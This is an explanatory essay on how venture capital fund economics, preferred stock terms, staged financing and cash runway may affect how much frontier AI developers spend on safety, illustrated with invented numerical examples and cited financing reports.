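# How venture financing structures shape safety investment at AI companies

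## What venture financing is, and who has paid for frontier AI

Venture capital is money that specialised funds invest in young, risky companies in return for part ownership. The funds expect most of these companies to disappoint and hope that one or two will grow enormously. According to *Adventure Capital*, a law-review history of the business, venture investors back fewer than one percent of the companies that start up in the United States each year, yet nearly half of those that reach the stock market. Several developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their day, relied on this money as they grew. These developers also decide how carefully to test a model and when to release it. Venture investors want very fast growth and a sale within about a decade, and it is an open question whether those demands change what a developer spends on safety.

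### From limited partner to exit

Venture funds adopted their present structure after an earlier one worked poorly. American Research & Development, a Boston firm that opened in 1946, sold its own shares to the public, and securities rules then made it hard for the firm to put more money into its companies. One holding, Digital Equipment Corporation, produced most of the firm's gains over a quarter of a century. In the 1960s the banker Arthur Rock tried a private partnership instead. He and a partner raised a little over $3 million from thirty wealthy individuals, invested it in about a dozen companies and paid the profits back on a set timetable. Later funds kept this design, and they attracted much more money after 1979, when the US Department of Labor let pension managers put part of their money into venture funds. New commitments rose from $100–200 million a year in the 1970s to more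 than $4 billion a year in the 1980s.

The money now comes from limited partners, the pension funds, endowments and other institutions that commit capital to a fund and take no part in running it. A venture firm manages the fund, usually for ten to twelve years. It charges a management fee, a yearly percentage of the money it manages (2 percent is common), which pays for salaries and offices. It also keeps carried interest, a share of the fund's profit, usually about 20 percent. If limited partners commit $500 million, ten years of fees at 2 percent take $100 million and leave $400 million to invest. If the fund's holdings then sell for $1.5 billion, the profit is $1 billion, of which the firm keeps $200 million, and the limited partners receive $1.3 billion.

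The fund buys equity, or shares in the ownership of a company. It does so in a funding round, a sale of new shares to one or more investors at an agreed price. A startup that survives usually holds several rounds. The price implies a valuation. If a fund pays $20 million for new shares in a startup that both sides value at $80 million beforehand, it owns a fifth of a company valued at $100 million. That figure extrapolates from what the newest investor paid for its shares, and nobody has offered $100 million for the whole company.

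Founders and employees hold common stock. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which entitles them to receive a set amount, called a liquidation preference, before common shareholders get anything. If the startup in the example sells for $30 million, the fund first takes back its $20 million and the other shareholders split the remaining $10 million. With common stock, the fund would receive only $6 million. If the startup sells for $1 billion, the fund converts its preferred shares into common stock and takes its fifth, $200 million. A lead investor often also asks for a seat on the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, and for the right to veto certain steps, such as a sale of the company.

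A pension fund can't pay pensions with a fifth of a private company, so the venture fund has to turn its shares into cash before its term runs out. The two main ways are to sell them when another company buys the startup, or to wait until the startup lists on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO) and then sell them to anyone. The fund then distributes the cash to its limited partners. Even a sound business is a poor venture investment if it would earn modest, steady profits for thirty years.

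### AI's share of venture money

AI companies took 82.7 percent of American venture investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to NVCA (2026), the trade association of American venture firms. That is the highest annual share in its data. American venture investment totaled $515.8 billion over those months, about 44 percent more than in all of 2021, the previous record year. In 2025, AI's share was about 65 percent in America and 53 percent worldwide, according to MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter that uses figures from the data firm PitchBook. According to PitchBook (2026), five companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly two-fifths of everything American startups raised through September.

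"Venture" has a loose meaning in these statistics. American venture funds raised $108.5 billion from limited partners in the same nine months, January to September, NVCA reports, while startups took in almost five times that amount. Funds also spend commitments from earlier years, but a gap that large suggests that other investors contributed too. OpenAI's March 2026 round alone came to $122 billion, more than the venture funds raised in those nine months. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, lists Nvidia and Amazon among roughly two dozen participants.

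Nvidia and Amazon are strategic investors, meaning operating companies that invest partly to win business or access. Amazon, for example, has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Such an investor earns money from the developer every month and has no ten-year fund to wind up, so its reasons to hurry a release or tolerate a delay can differ from a venture fund's. Sovereign funds, which invest a state's wealth, can also wait longer than a venture fund, and may want data centres or influence at home as well as a profit.

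### Who pays the leading developers

The table sorts the best-known developers by their main source of money and gives the date of the event behind each placing.

| Main source of money | Developers |
|---|---|
| Venture investors | Safe Superintelligence (round of April 2025); Thinking Machines Lab (round of July 2025) |
| A mix of venture funds, strategic investors and sovereign funds | OpenAI (round of November 2026); Mistral (round of September 2025); Moonshot AI (round of February 2024) |
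| Public shareholders | Anthropic (listed November 2026); xAI, as part of SpaceX (listed June 2026); Zhipu and MiniMax (listed January 2026) |
| The other business of a large parent company | Google DeepMind; Meta's AI laboratories; Alibaba's Qwen team; ByteDance's Seed team |

Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, comes closest to a pure venture case. The venture firm Greenoaks led its $2 billion round with $500 million, and Lightspeed Venture Partners and Andreessen Horowitz joined, as The Decoder reports. The company's valuation had risen more than sixfold in a few months, although it had neither a product nor a stated business model. Alphabet and Nvidia also invested, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, and Google supplies the company with chips. Thinking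 Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised a similar $2 billion in a round that Andreessen Horowitz led and Nvidia joined. Further large sums from chip or cloud companies would move either developer into the second row.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, then set up a for-profit arm that capped the returns of investors such as Microsoft and Khosla Ventures and left control with the nonprofit's board, as Fortune (2024) recounts. The cap was an attempt to raise venture money without offering investors the usual unlimited returns. A restructuring in 2025 replaced it with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, when its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential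 IPO*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later ruled out a listing that year, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*, and the company now plans one for 2027. Meanwhile, it has returned to private investors. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) names two participants in the first part of its latest round: the Japanese technology investor SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that the emirate's sovereign fund Mubadala helped to set up. OpenAI had hoped for up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so even the best-known developer cannot be sure of its next round.

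The listed group is new. In the third quarter of 2025, the three largest venture rounds in the world went to Anthropic ($13 billion), xAI ($5.3 billion) and Mistral ($2 billion), according to Crunchbase data reported by Reuters. By late November 2026, shares in two of the three were publicly traded. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and listed on 12 June in an offering that raised $75 billion, as Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports. xAI therefore belongs to two rows, because it is part of a larger company whose shares the public can buy. Musk holds 85.1 percent of the votes in SpaceX, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November, with Amazon holding 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares. Mistral remained with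 private backers, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, a strategic investor, led its 2025 round.

The developers in the last row don't need funding rounds. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Alphabet and Meta pay for their models largely out of advertising revenue. The Chinese developers fall into different rows. Zhipu and MiniMax took venture money and listed in Hong Kong, while Moonshot AI raised money from both Alibaba and venture funds. DeepSeek doesn't fit neatly into any row. The hedge fund High-Flyer founded it in 2023 and paid for the models that made it famous, so no venture investor was pressing for an exit when those models were released.

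These companies are hard to compare because those funded most purely by venture capital have the shortest product records, and the developers with the longest records have changed their funding sources over time. Early venture investors may also keep their shares for a time after a company goes public.

### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment here means the staff, computing power and testing time that a developer devotes to lowering the risk of harm from its models, and the revenue it gives up to do so. Outsiders can see some of these much better than others.

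People are the easiest part of safety investment to count. A developer employs researchers to look for dangerous abilities and build safeguards when it could have had them improve products instead. Outsiders can make a rough count from staff pages, job advertisements, paper author lists and public resignations, though job titles are a poor guide to who does safety work.

The share of computing power that goes to safety is much harder to see. Every safety test uses processor time that could have gone to training the next model. Only the developer knows how it divides that time, so outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish.

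Outsiders usually can't tell how long a company delayed a model, because they know when it came out but not when it could have. A long gap between two releases may reflect careful testing, a failed training run or a shortage of chips.

A developer forgoes sales when it withholds a model, turns a customer away or removes a feature that people would have paid for. Outsiders sometimes learn of the decision but hardly ever what it cost, since even the developer has to estimate sales that never took place.

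The source of a developer's money affects how much outsiders can check. *Adventure Capital* explains that American law requires extensive disclosure from listed companies but rather little from private ones. Most frontier developers were private in their early years. Listing helps only partly, because US accounting rules require companies to report research and development spending but not to list safety spending separately. Filings may also omit information about staff. Bloomberg Government reports that SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX's listing papers left out the departure of xAI co-founders after the takeover.

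Even if AI companies opened their books, safety spending would still be hard to measure, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it sell better. For example, training a model to follow instructions faithfully lowers one kind of risk and also pleases customers, so an accountant could reasonably record the cost as either safety or product development.

### Three predictions and a rival view

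If venture financing pushes developers towards risk, we should see three patterns. Developers that depend on venture money should spend less on safety than comparable developers with other backers, because safety spending rarely brings the growth that the next investor wants to see. They should release models sooner, because the cash from each round runs out and the fund itself has a limited life. And their investors should tolerate visible failures, meaning incidents, scandals or harms that outsiders learn of and can trace to a developer. A fund that expects most of its companies to fail and relies on one or two huge successes for its returns has little reason to abandon a fast-growing company over a scandal. This last prediction can be tested by checking whether investors keep funding developers after an incident, and on what terms.

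The rival view is that misconduct should fall after venture investors arrive, because investors improve how companies are run. *Adventure Capital* cites the legal scholars Michael Klausner and Kate Litvak, who credit venture investors with screening companies, monitoring them and "facilitating the professionalisation of these companies' management". For example, an investor may insist that an inexperienced founder hire a finance chief and a lawyer and set up a functioning board. But this oversight may do less to prevent harm to people who hold no shares, because investors have a stronger reason to stop a founder from wasting their money.

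The rival view also holds that ample funding can support safety. A developer with a long runway, the time it can operate before its cash runs out, need not rush out a half-tested product to pay its staff. At its launch, Safe Superintelligence promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and said its investors shared its aim, Fortune reported. Its later rounds show that some venture investors will pay for research with no product in sight. It is unclear whether the money buys safety, because even the investors have had only limited insight into the research, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder. Abundant capital can also pay for a larger training run instead. If abundant capital does make safety affordable, safety teams and testing times should grow after a big round and shrink as the cash runs down.

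Founders and investors choose each other, which complicates every one of these tests. A fund that backs a company with no product and the word "safe" in its name is probably not typical, and a careful developer with patient backers may have been careful before they invested.

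## Why fund returns reward risk, and how founders are brought to take it

The claim that venture money makes a developer less careful starts from a fund's reliance on one or two huge successes. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) measured returns on American startups that received their first early-stage venture round between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent lost money for their investors. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the amount invested, and they produced about half of all the money returned.

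Many sale prices were missing from the records, so Kerr and colleagues had to assume some of them. For instance, they counted an acquisition at an undisclosed price as returning 1.5 times its cost, although they suspected that most such deals were fire sales. The pattern held under a wide range of assumptions. It also matches William Sahlman's earlier figures from eleven early-stage venture firms, where 8 percent of investments brought in about 60 percent of the returns.

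Investors call this pattern a power law, though the term has a stricter meaning in mathematics. It means that the share of companies that return more than *x* times their cost is proportional to *x* raised to a fixed negative power, so enormous returns are rare but not negligible. The argument about risk depends only on venture returns being very lopsided, which they are whether or not they follow that exact curve.

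The pattern matters more because investors can't reliably pick the winners in advance. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave each company when first investing in it. The correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1, and companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as companies that failed. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and held a stake worth more than $4 billion by 2005, yet other venture firms had turned Google down. Partners who can't tell which company will be the next Google have a reason to want every company they fund to try for a result of that size.

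*Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023), by the legal scholars Broughman and Wansley, argues that this affects how investors steer companies as well as which ones they choose. It cites figures from one large limited partner showing that the most successful funds had more losing investments than other funds. It also cites a study that sorted venture funds by how much risk they carried from individual companies. The riskiest quarter of funds beat a standard benchmark by 2.55 percent every three months, while the least risky quarter fell short by 1.6 percent. Part of that link may be mechanical, because a fund that happens to own a company like Google will show both high returns and large swings.

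### Carried interest as an option

The people who manage a fund gain even more from extreme results than their limited partners do. A simple formula gives their carried interest, or carry:

carry = 0.2 × max(0, proceeds − committed capital)

Managers take a fifth of any proceeds, meaning all the money the fund's holdings bring in, above the committed capital, and they owe nothing if proceeds fall short of it. A call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, works the same way. Its owner uses it if the share rises above that price and otherwise lets it expire. Wider swings in the share price make the option more valuable, because a bigger rise increases the payout and a bigger fall can't push it below zero. Economists call this a convex payoff.

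A hypothetical $500 million fund pays $100 million in fees over ten years and invests $20 million in each of 20 companies. Thirteen return nothing, five return $20 million each, one returns $200 million and one returns $1 billion. Total proceeds are $1.3 billion, and the managers earn $160 million in carry. Without the best company, proceeds fall to $300 million, the limited partners lose $200 million and the managers earn no carry, even though another company returned ten times its cost.

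Managers do have some of their own money at stake. *Fund Economics Report 2025* (Shad and Dowd, 2025), which used records from funds administered by the software company Carta, found that managers of venture funds larger than $250 million typically contribute about 1.5 percent of the fund. In the invented fund, that is $7.5 million. If the best company failed, they would lose $3 million of it, far less than the $160 million of carry they would miss.

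Fees weaken the option effect more. *The Economics of Private Equity Funds* (Metrick and Yasuda, 2010) studied 238 funds raised between 1993 and 2006, including both venture funds and buyout funds, which buy established companies. It estimated that about two-thirds of the managers' expected revenue came from payments that did not depend on performance. Managers who live largely on fees have a reputation to protect, which a scandal at one of their companies could damage. But they also have to raise another fund every few years, and a spectacular success in the last fund is the best way to attract investors to the next.

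### One company, two plans

Suppose that one company in the invented fund can choose between a careful plan and a fast one. The careful plan has a 5 percent chance of bringing the fund $1 billion and a 60 percent chance of bringing it $20 million. The fast plan has an 8 percent chance of $1 billion and a 12 percent chance of $20 million. Otherwise the fund gets nothing. In millions of dollars, the expected proceeds are:

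- careful: 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.60 × 20 = 62
- fast: 0.08 × 1,000 + 0.12 × 20 = 82.4

The fund should prefer the fast plan even though it returns nothing four times in five. Because the fund holds twenty companies, it can choose whichever plan pays more on average, even if it has no appetite for risk.

The carry can push the managers further than that. If the other nineteen companies bring in $300 million, only the billion-dollar result will lift the fund above its $500 million line. The managers' expected carry is then $8 million under the careful plan and $12.8 million under the fast one. A plan with a 6 percent chance of $1 billion and no chance of anything smaller has lower expected proceeds than the careful plan, at $60 million, but the managers would still prefer it. If the fund already had another huge winner, every extra dollar would earn the managers 20 cents, and this distortion would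 disappear.

A founder has only one company. Suppose this one has $1 million of other wealth and a stake that will be worth $200 million if the fund gets $1 billion, or $4 million if the fund gets $20 million. Suppose too that the founder has log utility, a common way to model caution, in which each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Measured from the starting point, the expected gain in satisfaction is:

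- careful: 0.05 × ln 201 + 0.60 × ln 5 = 1.23
- fast: 0.08 × ln 201 + 0.12 × ln 5 = 0.62

This founder would value the careful plan as highly as a guaranteed fortune of $3.4 million, and the fast plan as highly as one of $1.9 million, even though the fast plan pays both the founder and the fund more on average. The founder and the fund disagree because nearly all of the founder's wealth is in one company.

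Investors can change this calculation. The table gives the founder's expected gain under four arrangements, all with the same invented odds.

| Arrangement | Careful plan | Fast plan | Founder's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from investors | 1.231 | 0.617 | Careful |
| Founder sells a quarter of the stake for $3 million | 1.905 | 1.746 | Careful, by less |
| Founder receives $3 million if the company fails | 1.716 | 1.726 | Fast, barely |
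| Investors' liquidation preference takes the founder's $4 million after a modest success | 0.265 | 0.424 | Fast |

Selling a quarter of the stake narrows the gap between the plans from 0.61 to 0.16, but it doesn't reverse the choice. The same $3 million paid only after a failure does reverse it, because the fast plan fails much more often. A liquidation preference works by removing the reward for modest success, which was most of the careful plan's appeal. It also leaves the founder much worse off, so a founder who understood the terms would want something in return.

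The same founder would choose the fast plan without any inducement if they had more than about $29 million in savings. Investors may therefore need to do little to persuade founders who are already rich, as some founders of leading AI developers were when they started.

### Monitors or risk-seekers

For about thirty years, the standard account has described venture investors as monitors. Broughman and Wansley trace it to Sahlman's work in 1990 and to the legal scholar Ronald Gilson, who brought it into legal scholarship in 2003. In this account, investors worry about adverse selection, because founders know more about their company than outsiders do, and those with the weakest companies may be the most eager to sell shares. Investors also worry about moral hazard, because founders may work less hard or spend the money on themselves once they have it.

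The usual venture contract addresses both. Founders accept a low salary and a large stake, which appeals most to people who believe in their company. Preferred stock puts the first losses from a poor sale on the founders, and only confident founders should agree to that. Investors pay in stages and sit on the board, so they can notice waste, cut off money or replace the chief executive. Sahlman and Gilson saw that a founder's shares resemble an option and might tempt the founder to gamble, but they expected watchful investors to prevent it.

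Broughman and Wansley think this account "gets risk backward". In their view, investors want more risk than founders do, and the two sides strike an unwritten bargain. The founder pursues the risky strategy, and in return the investor allows a secondary sale when the company grows, leaves the founder in charge when it struggles and arranges a soft landing if it fails. A soft landing may be a new job, money for the founder's next startup, or an acqui-hire, in which another company buys the startup mainly to employ its staff. Even a founder who knows that a strict board would make the company more valuable may prefer job security and some early cash.

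### The model in numbers

Broughman and Wansley's formal model has a founder who needs $20 million, half in each of two rounds. Many investors compete to provide it. After the first round the founder chooses a low-risk or a high-risk strategy. A coin flip then determines whether the company has started well or badly, the second round follows, and a second coin flip determines the price at which the company sells. The contract can't name the strategy, because nobody could describe it well enough in advance for a court to enforce. The four possible sale prices, in millions of dollars, are:

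| Strategy | Bad start, bad finish | Bad start, good finish | Good start, bad finish | Good start, good finish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 12 | 25 | 20 | 75 | 33 |
| High-risk | 0 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 50 |

The founder judges an offer by adding up three things:

expected payout − risk premium + private benefits

The risk premium is the amount the founder would give up to swap an uncertain payout for a certain one. Broughman and Wansley calculate it by assuming that satisfaction rises with the square root of wealth. They value private benefits, the pleasures of running one's own company, at $2 million.

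This founder chooses the low-risk strategy if the investors buy common stock, but the high-risk one if they buy participating preferred stock. Participating stock lets investors take back their $20 million first and then share in whatever is left. That remainder is $0, $5 million, $0 or $55 million under the low-risk strategy, and $0, $30 million, $0 or $130 million under the high-risk one. The high-risk strategy leaves at least as much in every case, so the founder gives up nothing by choosing it. This result depends on the chosen numbers, because the low-risk strategy's whole advantage in bad times, $12 million or $20 million, goes to the investors.

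Ordinary convertible preferred stock, whose holders must choose between taking their preference and converting to common stock for a share of the sale price, has a less certain effect on risk-taking. Broughman and Wansley acknowledge that it can discourage risk when the likely sale prices are near the point where investors would convert. They expect both kinds of preferred stock to have similar effects in most real cases, because both pay founders the most after an enormous success.

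Competition drives investors to accept a stake worth exactly what they pay for it. If *s* is the first investor's share of what remains after the preferences, then

10 = 0.25 × (10 + 20*s*) + 0.25 × (10 + 120*s*)

and *s* is 14.3 percent. Each bracket covers one of the two cases in which the company is worth anything. The 10 is the investor's own preference, and the 20 and 120 are what is left after both preferences and the second investor's share. The founder keeps the other 85.7 percent, which pays $17.14 million in one case, $102.86 million in the other and nothing half the time.

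The founder can take money from a monitor, who replaces the founder after a bad start, or from a founder-friendly investor, who has a reputation for never doing so. Replacing the founder raises the company's value by 10 percent, but the founder loses the $2 million of private benefits. The table shows what each offer of preferred stock is worth to the founder, in millions of dollars. Small differences are due to rounding.

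| Investor | Expected payout | Risk premium | Private benefits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 31.25 | 17.54 | 1 | 14.70 |
| Founder-friendly | 30 | 17.25 | 2 | 14.74 |
| Founder-friendly, with a $2 million secondary sale | 30 | 14.79 | 2 | 17.20 |

Without a secondary sale, the founder-friendly offer is ahead by only $40,000, and Broughman and Wansley say they designed the example to be close. Adding the sale makes a much bigger difference. If the company starts well, the investor pays the founder $2 million for 3.07 percent of what the common shareholders will receive. The founder's average payout stays at $30 million, but the founder no longer ends up with nothing if the company then fails.

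This advantage comes from the cash and has little to do with leniency. In the model, only the founder-friendly investor buys the founder's shares, on the grounds that a monitor would worry that the founder will work less hard afterwards or is selling because the shares are overpriced. If a monitor bought the same shares on the same terms, the founder's total would be $17.26 million, slightly more than the founder-friendly investor offers. Broughman and Wansley suggest that founders who have cashed out might accept closer oversight. An AI developer's investors could therefore keep the power to replace its founders while letting them sell shares.

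### Evidence for the bargain

Founders seem to keep their jobs longer than they used to. Broughman and Wansley cite a study from the mid-1990s in which 40 percent of founders running high-technology companies were replaced within forty months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, about 15 percent had replaced the founder within four years. The two samples differ, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Founders Fund, a well-known venture firm, has ruled out replacing founders.

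Founders also now sell some of their shares early more often. Such sales were rare when two co-founders of the discount website Groupon sold $300 million and $133 million of shares before its 2011 listing. By 2021, half of first and second large rounds included some cash for founders, according to a partner at a Silicon Valley law firm. Investors who act against a founder can also deter other founders from taking their money. After the venture firm Benchmark sued Uber's co-founder and former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, in August 2017, one founder said he would not raise money from the firm.

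It is harder to establish whether investors give these benefits in exchange for risk, because outsiders don't hear the advice investors give in private. Broughman and Wansley rely on public advice and on cases that later came to light. Parker Conrad, who ran the insurance startup Zenefits, recalled telling a board member from Andreessen Horowitz that he planned to hire 20 sales representatives by the end of 2014. The board member told him to hire five times as many. This advice fits the theory, but Zenefits became known through a scandal, and a company without one might have left a different impression.

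Other explanations fit the same facts. Competition for the best founders could make investors lenient even if they disliked risk. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, point to cheaper experiments. When a startup can test an idea for little money, investors can back many startups, supervise each one lightly and abandon most of them. This explains little about frontier AI, where even a first serious test can require an expensive training run. Competition for founders fits frontier AI better. Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion while promising to avoid product cycles, so its investors evidently did not require a quick release in return for good terms.

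### Share sales at AI developers

OpenAI's staff have sold about $15 billion of shares in three large sales. A Chinese news report, 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), puts them at $1.5 billion in 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion between the last two. Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought staff shares in the past, but in 2026 OpenAI bought the shares itself. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the total cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion in June, before the latest OpenAI sale.

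Anthropic's staff were less eager to sell. Investors were reportedly willing to buy $5–6 billion of shares early in 2026, but employees sold less than that. Some may have held back because they expected a better price after the company listed, according to 金融界. People as cautious as the founder in the model would have taken a fair price at once, so these employees either thought the offer was too low or minded the risk less.

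Unlike the sales in Broughman and Wansley's theory, these were open to large numbers of current and former employees, presumably including people who work on safety, and there is no sign that the company had to follow a particular strategy first. Founders at AI developers may have made separate sales. A board can approve a founder's sale in private without telling the rest of the staff, so the lack of news about such sales is weak evidence that they didn't happen.

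Cash doesn't necessarily make people at a developer more reckless. In the invented example, a richer founder moves towards the plan with the higher average payout, which was the fast plan only because of the odds assigned to it. If careful testing raised the average payout, a founder with money in the bank would have no financial reason to skip it. An employee whose savings are all in unlisted shares loses a great deal if delaying a model lowers the company's valuation. Having already sold some shares makes it easier to argue for the delay, or to resign.

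### When financial risk becomes danger to others

Broughman and Wansley call a strategy high-risk if it makes returns more volatile. This kind of risk to investors doesn't by itself imply harm to anyone else. Safe Superintelligence is a very risky investment because years of research could end without a product, but a company that releases nothing exposes few customers to a faulty model. A company could also earn steady profits from a product that hurts people. In a summary of their work, Broughman and Wansley note that their model leaves out effects on outsiders and that some of the gains may come at the expense of employees, consumers and communities.

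Their real cases can't show how often volatile returns and harm go together. Nobody can observe the strategies a startup turned down, so they look for companies with signs of unusual risk: heavy short-term losses, departures from good management practice and a greater chance of legal penalties. The last two signs are already close to misconduct, so companies chosen this way will tend to look harmful whether or not volatile returns usually lead to harm.

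Some investors' advice does connect the two. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a venture investor, recommends "blitzscaling", or putting speed ahead of efficiency when the future is uncertain. He says a startup should release a product that embarrasses it, may spend less on security and should "let fires burn" if they don't threaten its survival soon. The consequences of such shortcuts can fall on the company or on other people. PayPal had no solution to card fraud when it began processing payments, and it covered the losses itself. Uber, by Hoffman's account, sent job offers to engineers without interviewing them or checking references, and its other employees had to work with whoever joined. Hoffman accepts that synthetic biology needs tighter control of risk. An AI developer that thinks its models could help someone make a biological weapon has a similar reason to control risk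 more tightly.

For the invented fund, the value of a safety measure depends on what it does to the odds:

change in value = 1,000 × (change in the chance of $1 billion) + 20 × (change in the chance of $20 million) − cost

One extra percentage point on the chance of $1 billion is worth $10 million to the fund, while ten extra points on the chance of $20 million are worth only $2 million. Harm to outsiders enters the formula only if it changes one of those chances or adds to the cost. A fund will therefore resist delaying a promising product for a test that would prevent an injury nobody would trace to the company. But it should gladly pay for work that makes a huge success more likely, such as improving the reliability that a hospital or bank may demand before signing a large contract.

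Much of the dispute therefore depends on how much a visible failure reduces the chance of an extreme success. In the example, the fund prefers the fast plan because it has an 8 percent chance of $1 billion. If failures caused by haste cut that chance below about 6 percent, by driving away customers or leading regulators to ban the product, the fund would do better with the careful plan. Slower work can also be the more ambitious choice if a system that customers trust can enter markets closed to a hastier rival.

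How much an investor gains from risk also depends on the price they paid. Sequoia's stake in Google grew to 320 times its cost. An investor who bought OpenAI shares in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, would need the company to reach about $8.5 trillion to make ten times the money. Because the shares have less room to rise and much further to fall, such an investor gains less from a gamble than an early backer did, and one who has put a large share of a fund into a single developer can't count on other holdings to make up for the loss. Broughman and Wansley list the difference between early-stage investing and later growth capital among the caveats to their theory. The theory should describe a young laboratory's first backers better than the investors who now supply most of the money to the largest developers.

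Founder-friendly terms can also protect cautious founders. The private benefits in the model include the freedom to pursue one's own vision for the company, which for some founders may include slow and expensive testing. An investor who has promised never to replace such a founder can't easily force them to hurry.

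## Financing in stages: what each round pays a developer to show

In staged financing, investors fund a company round by round, so they can refuse to put in more money each time its cash runs low. Economists call this choice an option to abandon. Investors have it even if they have promised never to replace the founder.

An invented project shows how much the option can be worth. The project costs $100 million and has a 15 percent chance of bringing investors $600 million. Otherwise it brings them nothing. Investors who pay the whole cost at the start get back $90 million on average, so they lose $10 million. Now suppose that the first $20 million pays for a test that reveals whether the project will work. Investors spend the other $80 million only after a good result, and their expected profit in millions of dollars is:

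−20 + 0.15 × (600 − 80) = 58

Staging can make a project a good investment when funding it all at once would be a bad one. This can help an unusual safety idea as much as a product, if investors expect to profit from it. But staging also makes the founder's next payment depend on a test result, so work that doesn't improve that result earns nothing in the next round.

Roth's *Flexibility Versus Agency* (2018) models the trade-off between funding a company up front and funding it in stages. A company that receives more of its money at the start can operate more cheaply, but its investors can't wait for news before committing that money, and they stand to lose more if managers misuse it.

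Investors check more often when they would have less to recover from a failure. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors monitored more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending and higher market values relative to the accounting value of their assets. Machines can be sold if a company fails, but half-finished research may be worth nothing to anyone else. Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, found that investors based farther from a company used more rounds, with less time between them and less money in each.

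By these measures, a young AI laboratory should receive small sums at short intervals. The intervals have sometimes been short, but the sums have been enormous. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 and another $65 billion in May, according to *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026). Its valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between the two rounds. The short gap therefore probably reflects investors' eagerness more than their caution, and staging disciplines a developer only if its investors might refuse to fund the next round.

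### Dressing up the results

A founder who fears that investors will stop funding the company can improve it or just make it look better. In *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, Cornelli and Yosha (2003) use the term "window dressing" for inflating short-term performance so that investors are less likely to close the project. An earlier version of the paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), finds that the founder in the model always manipulates the performance signal if investors hold a simple mix of debt and shares.

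Suppose window dressing gets half of the hopeless projects in the invented example through the test. Each of these costs investors another $80 million, so their expected profit falls from $58 million to $24 million.

Cornelli and Yosha propose a convertible security as the remedy. A founder who exaggerates makes investors more likely to convert the security into shares, and so risks giving up much of the company. This is a mathematical model and does not estimate how often founders mislead investors. The remedy should be weaker at a developer whose valuation is rising fast, because everyone already expects the investors to convert.

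At an AI developer, window dressing might mean tuning a model to a well-known benchmark or choosing flattering examples for a demonstration. Staff who do this have less time for other work, including safety. The founder may also prefer not to test for problems before a round closes. If investors haven't asked whether a model can help someone build a weapon, a test for that ability might produce bad news and is unlikely to raise the share price. A convertible security does little to change this, since it protects investors from overpaying but gives them no new reason to care about harm to other people.

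### Eighteen months of cash

Fundraising schedules can discourage safety testing even when everyone is honest. Suppose a developer has $900 million and spends $50 million a month, so its money will last 18 months. Raising more takes four months, so it needs results to show investors by month 14. It plans to release a model in month 12. Two extra months of safety testing would fit, but a third would push the release to month 15. The new money would then arrive in month 19, a month after the old money ran out.

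The cost of the delay is roughly:

lost sales + (increase in the chance that the round fails) × (value lost if it fails)

Suppose the model would earn $20 million a month. Suppose also that the company is worth $4 billion if it raises the money and nothing if it doesn't. If the three-month delay makes failing to raise 10 percentage points more likely, the delay costs $60 million in sales and $400 million in expected company value. With $1.8 billion, or 36 months of cash, the developer wouldn't need results until month 32. The same delay would then cost only the $60 million, unless a rival used the time to take its customers.

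The developer in the first case has three options. It is short by one month's spending, so a $50 million loan from its existing investors would cover the gap. It could also cut spending by about 14 percent from month 12, or let investors try the finished model privately while the safety tests continue, which would work if they care more about what the model can do than about early sales. These options are easy for a developer that investors admire, but investors who already have doubts may refuse to help or demand a much larger stake because they know the company can't wait. A short runway is therefore most dangerous to safety at developers that are falling behind.

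### Drug companies with one product

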